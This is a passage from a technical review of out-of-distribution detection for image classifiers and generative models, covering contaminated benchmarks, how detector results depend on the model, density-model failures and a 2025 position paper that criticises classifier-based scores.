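The AUROC is only meaningful if the OOD images really are unfamiliar. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked this in *In or Out?* by looking through 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as ID if it showed any object from the 1,000 classes, even in the background. They found that 59.5% of the images in Places were ID, as were 57.0% in Species, 41.6% in SSB-hard and 25.6% in Textures. Only OpenImage-O (4.9%) and the iNaturalist plants (2.5%) were nearly free of ID images.

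Some of the overlap comes from the class names. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". Other objects from ImageNet-1K classes appear in the images by accident, such as a plate next to a table knife or a zebra among the "striped" images in Textures.

This kind of contamination can penalise the better classifier. One OOD image shows a flying fox, which has no ImageNet-1K class, in front of some oranges, which do. A vision transformer recognised the oranges confidently enough to pass the threshold, and the benchmark counted this as a detection failure. A ResNet-50 labelled the picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success. The strict definition is disputable here, since a user who wants to know what the animal is would want a warning, but it clearly applies to hay in a hayfield.

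When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the in-distribution (ID) images from four popular OOD test sets, FPR@95 fell sharply, in some cases by more than half. It fell more for the Mahalanobis score than for MSP, so the contamination had hidden part of the difference between them. On Species, more than 85% of the supposedly OOD images that a strong detector classified as ID contained objects from ID classes.

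Contamination also limits the AUROC that a good detector can reach. Suppose a detector ranks every truly unfamiliar image below every ID image, and treats the contaminated images like any other ID image. On SSB-hard, 58.4% of the OOD images then always rank correctly, and the other 41.6% do so half the time. The AUROC is

0.584 · 1 + 0.416 · 0.5 = 0.79.

With a perfect score on NINCO, the average for OpenOOD's near group would be about 0.90. The same calculation for the far group gives about 0.95. ASH scores slightly above that, at 0.957, which suggests that part of its score comes from rating some pictures of familiar objects as unfamiliar.

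NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", is Bitterwolf and colleagues' replacement. They inspected every candidate image themselves and dropped any that showed, or might show, an object from the 1,000 classes. They sorted the remaining images into 64 classes to show which ones a detector misses. The best detector they tested, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often labelled as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. The seals can be recognised from the photographs, since a transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, identified 92% of them correctly.

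The NINCO paper also includes 17 sets of artificial images that any detector should catch. With ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score failed to flag any of the plain black, white and grey images, although the same combination did well on NINCO's photographs. MSP flagged all the plain images. A broken or covered camera could produce such images, so this failure matters in practice, but an average over natural photographs does not show it.

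### New classes without a new style

Even a clean OOD set can differ from ImageNet in more than its classes. Most of NINCO's images come from other collections, so a detector might be reacting to a different kind of photograph. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to change the classes and as little else as possible. They took 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, which shares its collection process with ImageNet-1K. They left out any class that contains, or belongs to, an ImageNet-1K class, and pairs that are hard to tell apart, such as violas and violins. They also left out all living things, because their labels are inconsistent. More than half of NINCO's classes are species, so the two sets test rather different kinds of novelty.

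Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors, averaging over 13 convolutional networks. These are the AUROCs for five of them:

| Score | ImageNet-1K vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches of known classes vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.399 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

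On OpenImage-O, the maximum logit, energy and ASH all beat MSP by at least 0.03. On ImageNet-OOD, none of them beats MSP by more than 0.007, and ASH does slightly worse than MSP. Much of their advantage on OpenImage-O therefore seems to come from something other than the new classes.

The last column may show what that is. Here, sketches of ImageNet-1K objects are ID and photographs of new classes are OOD. A detector of new classes should rate a sketch as more familiar than a photograph, but all five AUROCs are below 0.5, so the detectors more often rate the photograph as more familiar. MSP is closest to chance, and the newer scores react more strongly to the change of style.

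Even a small change can have this effect. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that the classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier gave the same label with 98% confidence, and by MSP the photograph still ranked above 95% of the ImageNet-OOD images. By energy, it ranked above 99% of them before the zoom but only 84% afterwards.

They also ran detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about the training distribution, so the AUROC should be about 0.5. It was about 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but above 0.5 on blurred images and below 0.5 on noisy ones. Some of the response to blur and noise therefore comes from the scoring method and the network's structure, not from the training data.

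All 13 networks were convolutional and trained only on ImageNet-1K, so these results don't show that newer scores are useless for finding new classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that several feature-based scores clearly beat MSP on NINCO when the classifier was a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Later papers have adopted the cleaner sets, but some still use the old ones too. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO and ImageNet-OOD among its datasets, along with the older ImageNet-O. Bitterwolf and colleagues found familiar objects in 20.2% of the ImageNet-O images they checked.

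### Counting shifted images as in-distribution

The comparison with sketches raises a question that standard benchmarks avoid. Should a detector flag a sketch of a dog? Standard tests contain no such images on the ID side. In what Zhang and colleagues call "full-spectrum" detection, the OOD sets stay the same, but shifted images of known classes join the ID side. For ImageNet these come from three sources:

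- ImageNet-C, photographs with 15 types of artificial corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths
- ImageNet-R, pictures of known objects in other styles
- ImageNet-V2, a newer sample of photographs of the same 1,000 classes

Most detectors' AUROC fell by more than 0.10 on the near group. MSP, for example, fell from 0.760 to 0.608. MOS, a method that arranges the classes into larger groups during training, had the smallest drop, from 0.729 to 0.662.

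Zhang and colleagues regard flags on shifted images as mistakes. A person would not call a blurred dog an unknown object, and a system that discards flagged answers would lose correct ones. This argument is convincing when the classifier still labels shifted images correctly, but here it often did not. Its accuracy on the ID side fell from 76.2% to 54.4%, so it misclassified almost half the images that a detector is supposed to accept.

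The full-spectrum AUROC penalises a detector for flagging covariate-shifted images of known classes, even though many of those flags are useful warnings that the classifier is wrong. A lower score therefore shows that the detector confuses covariate shift with new classes, but not that it has become worse at warning of errors.

### The same network trained in 56 ways

Most of these benchmarks use a few standard classifiers. Krumpl and colleagues tested how much the result depends on training by running 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet-1K. The models included the original ResNet-50 and others trained with altered images, with contrastive learning (which teaches a network to give similar features to different views of the same image), or with newer recipes designed to raise accuracy. Some came from adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the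 model. The study used eight OOD test sets in four categories: OpenOOD's near and far sets, two "extreme" sets of small grey images (digits and clothing), and a "synthetic" set of NINCO's artificial images.

Krumpl and colleagues found that average OOD detection performance first rises with classifier accuracy and then falls, whereas earlier studies had suggested that a more accurate classifier makes a better detector. Among models up to the original model's accuracy of 76.19%, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Above that level it was −0.08, so accuracy explains almost none of the variation in AUROC there.

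The rise comes mainly from the adversarially trained models, which have lower accuracy and poorer detection. Among high-accuracy models, some training recipes seem to harm detection. MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one into another, can both improve accuracy. But they also compress the features and narrow the range of the top logits, which makes ID and OOD scores overlap more. ReAct, which clips unusually large features, and SCALE, a relative of ASH, get considerably worse at high accuracy, while other detectors hardly change.

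An analysis of variance divided the variation in AUROC among its sources:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Category of OOD set (near, far, extreme or synthetic) | 34.22% |
| Interaction of model and detector | 21.05% |
| Model alone | 9.69% |
| Detector alone | 7.08% |
| Other interactions | 17.35% |
| Unexplained | 10.62% |

The model–detector interaction, which arises because a detector can be good with one model and poor with another, has a share three times as large as that of the detector alone. The choice of detector explained little by itself in this study, although papers that introduce a new detector usually present its AUROC as a property of the method. The shares depend on the models and test sets included. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, on which all detectors struggle, the interaction's share rose to 33.4%.

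Several detectors with excellent published results, including ASH, SCALE and ReAct, did best or almost best with the original ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that the developers had fitted these detectors to that model. SCALE still had the best average rank over all 56 models, at 5.15 out of 21. An older method, GRAM, came second at 6.54 and varied less from model to model. But a method's name alone is evidently not enough to predict its result, since GRAM was among the weakest methods in OpenOOD, with AUROCs of 0.617 on the near group and 0.797 on the far group. Krumpl and colleagues used an implementation closer to the original method, which takes in more layers of the network, and their averages also include the extreme and synthetic images.

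The main limitation is that the study covers one architecture. Krumpl and colleagues limited it this way so that differences in network size and structure could not explain the results. A smaller check with vision transformers supported the main findings.

### A strong detector can be blind to errors

A benchmark's ID images include some that the classifier gets right and some that it gets wrong, and the usual AUROC pools them. Krumpl and colleagues separated the two groups, and the results for GRAM were especially striking.

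GRAM, which Sastry and Oore introduced in 2020, measures which features occur together. Each channel in a convolutional layer responds to some pattern, with a separate response for each position in the image. For each pair of channels, GRAM multiplies their responses position by position and adds up the products, so the sum is large when the two patterns tend to appear in the same places. It repeats this with the responses raised to higher powers. For every class, it records the smallest and largest value of each sum among the training images that the network assigns to that class. For a new image, it measures how far the sums fall outside the ranges for the predicted class, across many layers. It does not use the probability of that class.

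Krumpl and colleagues report these AUROCs, which summarise the results for all 56 models and four OOD categories:

| Score | Right vs wrong answers, ID only | Correctly classified ID vs OOD | Misclassified ID vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.8475 | 0.9072 | 0.6770 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.6315 | 0.8913 | 0.8396 |
| GRAM | 0.5003 | 0.8967 | 0.8966 |

GRAM separates ID from OOD images equally well whether or not the classifier labelled the ID images correctly. Among ID images alone, it is no better than chance at separating correctly labelled images from mislabelled ones. So a detector can be very good at recognising unfamiliar images and still give no information about the model's errors on familiar ones.

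The table also shows that GRAM's advantage in the usual AUROC comes entirely from ID images that the classifier gets wrong, which GRAM separates from OOD images better than MSP does. On ID images that the classifier gets right, MSP is slightly better. With an accuracy of 76%, MSP's combined AUROC would be about 0.76 · 0.907 + 0.24 · 0.677 = 0.85, compared with 0.90 for GRAM.

Yang and colleagues found the same thing when they examined the maximum logit's small lead over MSP on ImageNet-OOD. The two scores ranked the OOD images almost identically, but the maximum logit scored misclassified ID images as more familiar than MSP did. When they counted those images as inputs to flag, along with images from new classes, MSP had the higher AUROC, 0.869 against 0.841.

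Krumpl and colleagues regard a score's independence from the classifier's correctness as a virtue, because it suggests that the score reflects a real change of distribution. This independence is useful for some purposes. A biologist searching camera-trap photographs for species missing from a classifier's list doesn't want to review badly lit pictures of known species, even those the classifier has mislabelled. The same is true for an engineer checking whether a new kind of product has appeared on a conveyor belt.

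The same property is a defect for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. Suppose a classifier is right on 76% of familiar images, and its user uses the score to discard the 5% that look least familiar. If the score is unrelated to correctness, about a quarter of the discarded answers are wrong, the same share as among the rest, so accuracy stays at 76%. GRAM would still help this user detect new classes, but finding errors on familiar images requires another score, such as MSP.

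### What a flag leaves open

Even when a detector correctly flags an OOD image, the user may not know what to do next. A noisy image might need cleaning, while an image of a new class might need a new label. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether the score itself can show what has changed. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, they used five very different kinds of OOD input:

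- CIFAR-10 images with small adversarial changes, designed to mislead the classifier
- mirror images
- images with 20% of the pixels blacked out
- butterflies
- handwritten digits

The first three kinds of image still show one of the classifier's classes, while the last two show new classes. With both logit-based and feature-based detectors, the scores for each kind shifted away from those of ordinary CIFAR-10 images but overlapped heavily with the scores for the other kinds. Scores for the mirrored and adversarial images tended to be closest to the ID scores, and those for the butterflies and digits farther away, but the differences were too small to tell the kinds apart reliably.

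To measure the overlap, Jaziri and colleagues trained a small network to predict the kind of OOD input from the detector's score. With the energy score, the network was right 43% of the time, although the average AUROC for ID against OOD was 0.82. With the Mahalanobis score, the figures were 50% and 0.84. Guessing among five equally common kinds would give 20%, so the scores carry some information about the kind of shift, but too little to choose a response. With ImageNet as the ID set, most of the scores hardly separated ID from OOD, so the network's failure to identify the kind of shift there adds little evidence.

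Jaziri and colleagues also proved that some shifts cannot be detected from a single score. Many different images can receive the same score, so some of them can become more common and others rarer without changing how often each score occurs. No test that uses only the score, whatever its threshold, can then distinguish the new distribution of images from the original. The proof does not show that real shifts will take this form.

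Giving the small network the scores of all ten detectors at once raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 71%. Jaziri and colleagues' method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. DISC adds noise to an input at several strengths, uses the model to remove it, and compares the images before and after with several measures of similarity. It also reached 71% on CIFAR-10, and it reached 62% on ImageNet, compared with 34% for the ten combined scores. These results required labelled examples of every kind of shift in question. When a clustering algorithm grouped the inputs without labels, DISC's accuracy was 51% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on ImageNet.

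## Image models that rate unfamiliar pictures as more likely than their training data

Most of the detectors described so far start from a classifier, which learns to tell its classes apart. A generative model instead learns the distribution of the training images. For any image x, it estimates p(x), the density of the training data at x, so a low value should mean that the image is unfamiliar. Christopher Bishop proposed screening a network's inputs this way in 1994. The ideal score for detection is the likelihood ratio. The density is only its denominator, but it is the part that a model can learn from ID data.

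Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea on three types of image model:

- Glow, a normalizing flow, which converts an image through reversible steps into a vector that should follow a standard Gaussian distribution
- PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it
- a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it

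They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more likely image. Glow gave these averages:

| Training images | Test images from the same source | Images from another source |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |

The model trained on animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) assigned far higher likelihood to house numbers than to new pictures of the same kind as its training data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. PixelCNN and the VAE failed in the same way on both pairs. Glow also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers after training on celebrity faces (CelebA) or ImageNet, but a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

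Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained their own Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.055 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers. Reversing the score would raise this to 0.945, but it would lower the AUROC of the Glow trained on house numbers and tested against CIFAR-10 from 0.991 to 0.009.

### Plain images score higher

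A flow's log-likelihood has two parts:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first part of the flow's log-likelihood is the Gaussian log-density of the vector f(x), and the second measures how much the flow stretches the space around x. House numbers scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the first part and much higher on the second. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore built a version of Glow in which the second part is the same for every image, but it still assigned house numbers a higher likelihood.

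Their explanation is that house-number images vary less. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN has a smaller variance in all three colour channels. In one dimension, if a model's density is N(0, 1), the average log-density of data with mean 0 and variance v is

−½ log(2π) − v/2,

so any data with a variance below 1 beat the model's own samples. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar expression for their modified Glow and found that it favours house numbers whatever the network's weights. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. As a check, they moved pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both datasets rose. Images of a single colour scored highest of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

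The derivation assumes equal means and uses a second-order approximation that the paper calls crude. It does not cover the ordinary Glow, PixelCNN or the VAE, but the pattern across datasets is consistent with it. ImageNet has the largest variance, and a Glow trained on it assigned higher likelihoods to all three of the less varied datasets than to ImageNet itself.

### The densest region can be almost empty

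Glow assigned high likelihoods to house numbers but never generated anything like one. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation from high-dimensional geometry. A standard Gaussian in d dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all its samples lie at a distance of about √d, because there is far more volume at that distance than near the centre. For d = 3,072, that distance is about 55. The density at the centre is e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than at a typical sample, yet samples almost never fall near the centre.

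The region where samples do occur is the typical set. It contains the inputs whose −log p(x) is close to the distribution's entropy, which is the average of −log p over its own samples. A typicality test therefore flags inputs that are too likely as well as those that are too unlikely. Nalisnick and colleagues averaged −log p(x) over a batch of inputs and flagged the batch if the result was too far from the average on the training set. They set the tolerance by resampling held-out ID images. These are the shares of OOD batches that the test flagged:

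| Glow trained on | OOD images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test wrongly flagged only 1–2% of ID batches. But when the CIFAR-10 model was tested on CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, it caught only about 20% of OOD batches, even with 150 images per batch. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images peaked at almost the same value as those of the faces, so no test based on likelihood alone could separate them reliably. The reliance on batches is also a limitation because, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out, inputs in most applications do not arrive in groups that are all ID or all OOD.

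Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. The Gaussian's centre is atypical if one measures distance from the centre, but typical if one measures the average of the coordinates, which is close to 0 for almost every sample. The point (1, 1, …, 1) is at the typical distance, √d, but its average coordinate is 1, which for d = 3,072 is 55 standard deviations from the expected value.

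### Subtracting a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced the high likelihoods to the background. When they trained a PixelCNN on Fashion-MNIST, its likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels in an image, and digits have a lot of black around them. To cancel this effect, they trained a second model of the same design on damaged copies of the training images, usually replacing 10–20% of the pixels at random. The damage destroys the objects but leaves much of the general statistics intact. The new score is

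log p(x) − log p_background(x).

If both models predict the background equally well, the background cancels out and only the objects affect the comparison. The same method works on DNA, where the confounder is the share of the letters G and C. The ID data for DNA were short sequences from ten classes of bacteria known before 2011, and the OOD data came from classes discovered after 2016.

| ID vs OOD | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, best version of the ratio |
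|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Known vs newly discovered bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The gains are large but depend on choosing a good background model. Ren and colleagues tuned theirs on other OOD data, such as greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the second row. Valdenegro-Toro notes that a user must first discover what the background statistics are. *Resultant* (2024) shows that subtracting the background term widens the average gap between ID and OOD scores only if the background model gives the OOD inputs a higher likelihood than the ID inputs. This is plausible for house numbers but not guaranteed for other datasets. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), Choi, Yoon and colleagues found OOD datasets on which detectors trained with perturbed images fail. *Input complexity and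 out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) corrects the likelihood for image complexity instead of using a second model.

### What a flow learns from pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the cause in how flows are built. A typical flow consists of coupling layers, each of which hides some pixels and uses a small network to predict them from the rest. Better predictions give the image a higher likelihood. In the usual checkerboard pattern, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and copying their colour gives a good prediction for almost any picture. A flow trained only on images of clothing also predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. Images of house numbers have large patches of one colour, which makes them even easier to predict than CIFAR-10 images.

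If this is the cause, making copying harder should help. Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the small networks so they could pass on less information. The flow trained on clothing then gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits, but a flow trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces. They also trained flows to lower the likelihood of one OOD dataset. This worked for that dataset but did not carry over to others. For example, a flow that had learned to reject faces still gave house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

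Training the flow on features from an ImageNet classifier instead of pixels worked much better. The AUROC rose from 0.06 to 0.73 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and from 0.06 to above 0.999 for faces against house numbers. But the detector then depends again on which features a classifier has learned.

### A bad estimate, or the wrong quantity?

The typicality explanation requires house numbers to lie in a region of the CIFAR-10 distribution that has high density but is so small that samples never come from it. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concludes from this that a model can fail as a detector without being a bad model. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, find the assumption implausible, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from the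 source of CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many draws. The true density there should be zero, and a perfect model would separate the two datasets with an AUROC of 1. On this view, the density is a suitable score, but the models estimate it badly.

Even a tiny estimation error can cause this failure, however. If the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 were mixed with a Glow trained on house numbers, and the second were given a weight of 10⁻³⁰, the mixture would practically never generate a house number, and its likelihood on CIFAR-10 would not measurably change. The second Glow gives house numbers an average of 2.06 bits per dimension, and the small weight would add only 100 bits per image, or 0.03 bits per dimension. The mixture would therefore average at most 2.09 on house numbers, against 3.46 on CIFAR-10, and so rate house numbers as more likely. The failure may well be an estimation error, as Zhang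 and colleagues argue, but training for likelihood does almost nothing to correct it.

In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue that the likelihood ratio is the principled method in its own right, whereas researchers had presented it as a fix for a density score that should have worked. The disagreement depends on whether ID and OOD inputs overlap. A perfect density model is enough if they don't, but even a perfect one can rank inputs badly if they do.

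### A perfect density model that is not the best detector

Li and colleagues illustrate the second case with an input x that is a single number. A random ID input X follows N(0, 1), and a random OOD input Y follows N(2, 1).

The true density of the ID data falls as x moves away from 0 in either direction, so it ranks inputs by |x|. Its AUROC is the probability that |X| < |Y|, which is the same as Y² − X² > 0, or

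(Y − X)(Y + X) > 0.

Both factors follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 2. They are also independent, because X and Y have equal variances. Each is positive with probability Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.414) = 0.921, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The product is positive when both factors are positive or both are negative:

AUROC = 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855.

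The likelihood ratio is

r(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(2x − 2),

which rises with x. Its AUROC is the probability that Y > X, or 0.921, the highest that any score can reach here. The density loses ground on inputs far to the left. It treats x = −2 as more suspect than x = 1.5, although the first is about 400 times more likely to occur under the ID distribution than under the OOD one, while the second is 2.7 times more likely to occur under the OOD distribution.

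A wrong model can do better. If its density is centred on m instead of 0, it ranks inputs by |x − m|, and the same argument gives

AUROC = 0.921 · q + 0.079 · (1 − q), with q = Φ(√2 · (1 − m)).

At m = −1 this is 0.919, and as m goes to −∞ it approaches 0.921, even though the model's fit to the ID data gets worse without limit. At m = 1 it is 0.5. Whether an error helps or hurts depends on where the OOD inputs are, which someone fitting a model to ID data does not know.

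### Changing the units changes the ranking

Li and colleagues add that the density depends on how one records the data. If y = g(x) for some smooth one-to-one function g, the density of y is

p(y) = p(x) / |g′(x)|,

because stretching a region spreads the same probability over more space. The ID and OOD densities are both divided by the same factor, so it cancels in their ratio.

Suppose x has a standard normal distribution and someone records eˣ instead of x. Up to additive constants, the log-density changes from −x²/2 to −x²/2 − x, which equals −(x + 1)²/2. The perfect density now ranks inputs by the distance of x from −1 instead of from 0. Recording e⁻ˣ moves the centre to 1.

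| Recorded quantity | AUROC, true density | AUROC, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.855 | 0.921 |
| eˣ | 0.919 | 0.921 |
| e⁻ˣ | 0.5 | 0.921 |

All three records contain the same information, and the density is exactly right in each. But this cannot fully explain the result for the house numbers, because the PixelCNN of Nalisnick and colleagues also failed. That model assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, and relabeling the values does not change those probabilities.

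### Better models of the data, but not better detectors

Li and colleagues also tested whether a better fit to real ID data improves detection. In one experiment, they took the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score, fitted to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, and made the fit worse in steps by moving the covariance matrix towards the identity matrix. The likelihood of the ID data fell, but the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.

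Another experiment used RealNVP flows of different sizes, trained on celebrity faces, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The flows with the worst fit detected OOD images poorly. Detection improved with better fit at first, then worsened among the best-fitting flows. So a better density model can improve detection, but it doesn't do so reliably.

The third experiment used the Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator trained on ImageNet. A diffusion model's average error in removing noise from an image gives an approximate bound on that image's likelihood. As a detection score, this error worked reasonably well on iNaturalist's plant images but failed badly on the Textures dataset's images of surface patterns. The model often reconstructed noisy textures accurately, although it had not trained on that dataset. Some Textures images contain ImageNet objects, but this overlap alone would still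 allow an AUROC of about 0.87, so it cannot explain the failure.

Li and colleagues think that a detector should model only the differences that matter to its user. They imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model that learns the frequency of each breed will rate any particular dog as 100 times less likely than any particular cat. These ratings describe the data correctly but don't help detect that a horse is neither a dog nor a cat.

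These results count against using the diffusion loss as a score, but they don't rule out other detectors that use a diffusion model. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) describes an alternative. It trains a network on images with several levels of noise to estimate the gradient of the log-density, which is closely related to what a diffusion model learns. A second, simpler model then learns which combinations of gradient sizes are normal for ID images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, all three versions of this second model beat the earlier likelihood-based methods, including the ratio of Ren and colleagues. The method learns only from ID images, so its success on this pair does not guarantee that other kinds of unfamiliar image will have unusual gradients.

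## The 2025 argument that classifiers cannot answer the detection question

Li and colleagues mainly criticise detection with classifiers, which supply most of the scores in use, and mention problems with density models only in passing. They published the argument at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a format for arguments about the direction of a field.

Li and colleagues argue that both families of scores measure the wrong thing. A feature-based score measures whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, and a logit-based score measures whether the classifier is unsure which of its known classes applies. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source than the training data. Both depend on what the network learned to tell its classes apart, so Li and colleagues expect little improvement from better formulas and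 call the whole approach "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix".

### Dogs shown to a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks

Their simplest demonstration uses three CIFAR-10 classes. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on images of dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the ID images from the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

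The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Fur or four legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have both. Training does not reward features that separate cats from dogs. If two groups of images have the same distribution of features, no function of those features can separate them, including distances, nearest-neighbour scores and anything computed from the logits.

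A classifier can mistake an unfamiliar class for a known one even when the two do not look alike. Li and colleagues trained a small network, LeNet-5, on automobiles and trucks. It labelled many dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

These examples are extreme because a network can tell two or three classes apart using very few features. A classifier with 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, has to learn far more features.

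### Missing features and irrelevant ones

Li and colleagues tested how well features separate ID from OOD inputs in two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, using ImageNet-OOD, iNaturalist and Textures as the OOD sets. For each combination of model and OOD set, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an "oracle", on labelled ID and OOD features and tested it on held-out features. A real detector has no such OOD examples, so they treat the oracle's AUROC as a proxy for the best that any feature-based detector could do. They attribute any shortfall from an AUROC of 1 to indistinguishable features. On the harder OOD sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly.

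The Mahalanobis score fell well short of the oracle, and Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to irrelevant features. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the ID and OOD features together. They then kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average and closed nearly all of the gap for the vision transformers.

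A simple model shows why irrelevant features are so costly. Suppose an ID input has d independent features, each following N(0, 1), and an OOD input differs only in one of them, which has a mean of 3. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the squares of all d features. For large d, its AUROC is approximately

Φ(δ² / √(4d + 4δ²)), with δ = 3.

With 100 features, ID inputs have an average squared distance of 100 and a standard deviation of about 14, and the shift adds only 9 to the average. The AUROC is about 0.67, and it falls to about 0.56 with 1,000 features. A detector that used only the relevant feature would have an AUROC of 0.97, but ID data alone are not enough to identify that feature.

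On real images, the relevant directions also depend on the OOD set. For one of the transformers, the best 32 directions for detecting ImageNet-OOD made the Mahalanobis score worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist.

Some methods try to discount irrelevant features using ID data alone. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts an input's distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. Li and colleagues found that this helped with ResNets but made almost no difference, or hurt, with vision transformers. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Across eight OOD sets, the relative version raised the average AUROC from 0.740 to 0.856 for a ResNet-50 and lowered it from 0.894 to 0.890 for a vision transformer.

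However, ID data can expose at least one harmful feature. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) investigates why the Mahalanobis score works well with some transformers and poorly with others. FPR@95 on NINCO was 58.2% with a SwinV2 model of 87.1% accuracy, but 31.3% with a less accurate transformer. The cause was the length of the feature vectors, which varied much more in the SwinV2 model than the Gaussian assumption allows. Images with short vectors received ID-like scores whether they were ID or OOD. The Mahalanobis score often misses plain black or single-colour images because they cause little activity in a network and so have short vectors.

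To fix this, Müller and Hein scale every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the Gaussians. The scaling requires no OOD data. It improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models, and with a large ConvNeXt V2 it lowered FPR@95 on NINCO to 18.4%. Some of the harm from irrelevant features, which Li and colleagues describe as unavoidable, can therefore be avoided, although scaling cannot help where detecting different OOD sets requires different feature directions.

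### When uncertainty is about the label

Logit-based scores have another problem, because a classifier can be unsure about a familiar image. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many photographs show several objects. Li and colleagues used existing human annotations to find the images that fit more than one label. Classifiers were much less certain about these than about other ID images, and the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

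The opposite mistake is assigning high confidence to an unfamiliar image. Every logit-based score had an AUROC close to chance on the "striped" images in Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues found a zebra among these images, so some of the confidence may have been justified.

Li and colleagues also calculated FPR@95 for 14 models on the same three OOD sets. The average was 66.5% for MSP, and above 60% for the maximum logit, energy and the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Results varied widely between models. On ImageNet-OOD, FPR@95 for MSP was 83% with a ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest transformer.

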